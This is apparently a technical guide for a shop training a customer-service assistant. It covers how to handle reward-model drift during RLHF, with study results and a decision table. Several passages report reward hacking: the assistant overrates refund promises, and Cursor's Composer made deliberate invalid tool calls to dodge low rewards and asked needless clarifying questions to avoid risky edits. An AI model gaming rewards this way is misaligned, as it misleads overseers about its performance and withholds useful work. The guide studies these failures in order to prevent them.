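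On Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the win rate against reference summaries was 62.9% with ordinary PPO, 71.4% after one correction and 73.6% after two, averaged over three seeds. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained on general instructions improved less, from 66.1% to 69.5%. The method also worked when a language model, GPT-4.1 nano, supplied the labels and judged the results.

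Much of the gain may come from moving the KL reference. In a single-seed test, ordinary PPO reached 59.6%, PPO with the moving reference and the original reward model reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The moving reference alone accounted for about two thirds of the improvement.

The reweighting was also very mild. Raw weights vary enormously for long replies, so Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power 0.001. A pair that has become $e^{100}$ times less likely still gets a weight of about 0.90. Powers up to thirty times as large did no better. The theory behind the correction is sound, but these experiments don't make clear how much the weights themselves contribute.

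Giving the shop's refund comparisons more weight would mostly train the reward model further to favour promising a refund, because that was the right answer in 90% of them. The extra weight could help if the network has the capacity to use the purchase date but has learned to rely on it too little. Otherwise, the shop needs new comparisons from late customers.

Moving the KL reference is simple with LoRA, since the program only has to keep a frozen copy of the current adapter. But it lets the assistant drift further from its starting point, which is dangerous if the reward model is wrong about refunds. The shop should keep measuring the KL from the original assistant as well as from the new reference.

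### Updating the reward model during the run

A reward model that learns throughout the run could in principle follow the policy more closely. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, R2M. It takes as input the text of a reply and the policy's hidden states, the internal features it computes for each token. A small attention module combines the two, and a scoring head produces the reward. Training updates the module and the head at every step, while the much larger language model inside the reward model stays frozen. The hidden states have little influence on the reward at first and more as the run proceeds.

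R2M needs no new labels because it trains the reward model on that model's own scores. At each step, it takes the highest- and lowest-scoring replies to a message and trains the reward model on the pair, treating the higher-scoring reply as the better one. Scores within each group of replies tend to bunch together late in training, so an extra loss term spreads them out.

Huang and colleagues added R2M to RLOO, a policy-gradient method whose baseline for each reply is the average score of the others in its group. The length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.4% with a frozen reward model to 34.5% with R2M. On Reddit summaries, a smaller model's win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference data also improved, from 72.3% to 78.6% in the Llama run.

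Surprisingly, a reward model can improve by learning from its own judgments, and the hidden states seem to be essential to this. When the program updated an ordinary scoring head in a similar way, the Llama model reached 31.0%, but the win rate on summaries fell to 66.9%, well below the result with a frozen reward model. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the Llama result to 25.4%.

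The labels are the main worry for the shop. The refund promise has the highest score for the six-week customer, so it would win its pair every time and its lead would grow. Huang and colleagues argue that the term that spreads out the scores doesn't favour either of two equally good replies, because random errors cancel out over many samples. But a reward model that always gives extra points for mentioning the warehouse makes the same error each time, so the errors would not cancel. The shop would also no longer be able to compare raw scores from different steps without a second, frozen reward model.

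Keeping some older data may limit such errors. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates two policy updates with one reward model update. It trains the reward model on a mix of comparisons chosen to track the policy's changes and pairs that the original reward model labelled. When trained only on the comparisons that track the policy, the reward model became slightly worse.

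#### Retraining with true labels can fail too

Gauthier and colleagues study a loop in which every new comparison is labelled according to the true objective, and find that training can still fail. Ordinary training does not account for the feedback loop between the policy and the reward model. The policy concentrates on replies that the reward model overrates, and the reward model's next training data come from that narrow range of replies. In their small simulations, the policy first improved and then drifted away from the true optimum. This was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true objective.

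Their remedy makes the policy anticipate the next update. If $r$ is a reply's score and $U$ its true value, one training step on that reply with learning rate $\eta$ changes its score by roughly

$$-\eta\,(r-U)\,\|\nabla_\phi r\|^2,$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights. An overrated reply is about to lose points, so the method subtracts some of them in advance. In practice $U$ is unknown, and a simple substitute is the change in score between the last two versions of the reward model. If retraining has just lowered the refund promise from 2.0 to 1.6, the program deducts a further 0.4 times a chosen coefficient.

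A version for pairwise preferences was tested on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a LoRA adapter. A frozen language model stood in for the true judge, and only the reward model's scoring head was trainable. A version with access to the true judge beat ordinary retraining in 63.2% of decided comparisons. The practical version won 54.6% of its decided comparisons, and 374 of its 817 total comparisons were ties. The experiment had no run with a frozen reward model, so it doesn't show whether retraining this way beats freezing.

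### Sharing an adapter between writing and judging

Using a single adapter for the policy and the reward model can save memory, but Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, found a drawback to giving one adapter several tasks. They trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO and scored each program by the share of its tests that passed. In a second run, the same adapter also learned to repair failed programs and, with a much smaller weight, to choose the better of two programs.

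| After five rounds | KL from the start | HumanEval, first attempt | Average tokens per training program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 79.6% | – |
| Writing only | 0.0024 | 79.6% | About 180 |
| Writing, repairing and judging | 0.0822 | 77.1% | 95 |

Neither run trained on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Measured by KL, the shared adapter moved about 34 times as far as the other run's, even though its run had the stronger KL penalty. Its programs averaged 185 tokens in the first round and then became much shorter.

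The difference on HumanEval is about four problems and each run used one seed, so it could be chance. The gap in KL is much less likely to be chance, but part of it may come from the extra training steps in the shared run. Most of the added training was on repair, so judging may not have caused the drift. Both runs took their rewards from executing the code, so the experiment tests sharing an adapter and can't show whether to freeze a reward model.

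Batjargal and Tomuro suggest separate adapters on a shared base, which the shop already has. If the shop retrains its reward adapter between rounds, it should leave the policy adapter unchanged, and the program should rerun the probe set before training resumes.

### Adapters that learn from live use

A company can use its customers' reactions as the reward instead of staff comparisons. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with its coding model Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. The company serves one version, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, runs its test suites and releases the next version if it finds no serious regressions. The short cycle keeps the training data close to the current policy. In A/B tests, users kept Composer's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13%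 fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

Composer still found ways to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a file reader. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the low reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. The rate of edits was falling sharply when Cursor caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward again.

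Cursor updates all of Composer's weights, so this is evidence about live feedback, not adapters. Baseten sketches how a rank-1 adapter might learn on the same machines that serve customers. The program would swap in new adapter weights between requests, merge them into the base model during quiet periods, and keep recent changes so it could undo them. The sketch includes no results from a running system. Baseten's researchers have since become unsure that LoRA is the right tool, because repeated merging can still make a model forget. They expect the approach to suit narrow tasks that change little.

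Merging the adapter into the shop's shared base would also change the reward model and the reference policy. The shop can get most of the benefit by keeping adapters separate and releasing a new one every week or two. It would first send the new adapter a small share of messages, and could go back to the old one by loading a file of under 100 megabytes.

Customer ratings would also be a poor reward for this assistant. A customer who is promised a refund after the deadline will probably rate the reply highly before finding out that the refund isn't coming. Later outcomes, such as whether staff had to withdraw a promise, would take longer to collect but would reflect what the shop wants much more closely. They would also help staff choose which replies to compare for the next reward model.

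### Choosing what to do

The shop should first rule out a faulty program and unsuitable settings, since new labels would fix neither. If the reward model is at fault, the shop should restore a good checkpoint before collecting comparisons. Those comparisons should include replies from the restored assistant and some of the bad replies that scored highly, so that the new reward model learns to tell them apart.

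| Observation | Likely cause | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The probe set's raw scores change | The reward model isn't really frozen | Stop, fix the program, and restart from a checkpoint before the change |
| The held-out win rate is rising and staff accept the top-scoring replies | The reward model is still a good guide | Keep it frozen and continue within the KL budget |
| The win rate has levelled off and staff find no new faults | The reward model has little more to teach | Stop and keep the best checkpoint |
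| The replies get worse, but the reward model agrees with staff as often as before | Unstable training or unsuitable settings | Keep the reward model, restore a checkpoint, and change the learning rate or KL penalty |
| Agreement with staff falls on the assistant's new replies, and the old comparisons include correctly judged examples like them | Policy drift | Reweight the old comparisons and test the corrected reward model on new staff judgements |
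| Top-scoring replies share a fault that the old comparisons don't cover | The reward model is extrapolating badly | Collect new comparisons, pool them with the old ones, retrain, and start a fresh adapter |
| Agreement falls on a new type of message, though the assistant hasn't changed | The mix of messages has shifted | Leave those messages out of training until staff have compared replies to them |
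| The shop changes its refund policy | The old labels no longer match the objective | Relabel the affected comparisons and replace the reward model before further training |
| A new reward model barely changes the assistant's behaviour | The assistant rarely produces the better replies | Start a fresh adapter, or continue from a much earlier checkpoint |
| Reward rises after each update to a reward model that trains with the policy, but the win rate doesn't | The scores have shifted, or the reward model is reinforcing its errors | Freeze the reward model and collect independent labels |
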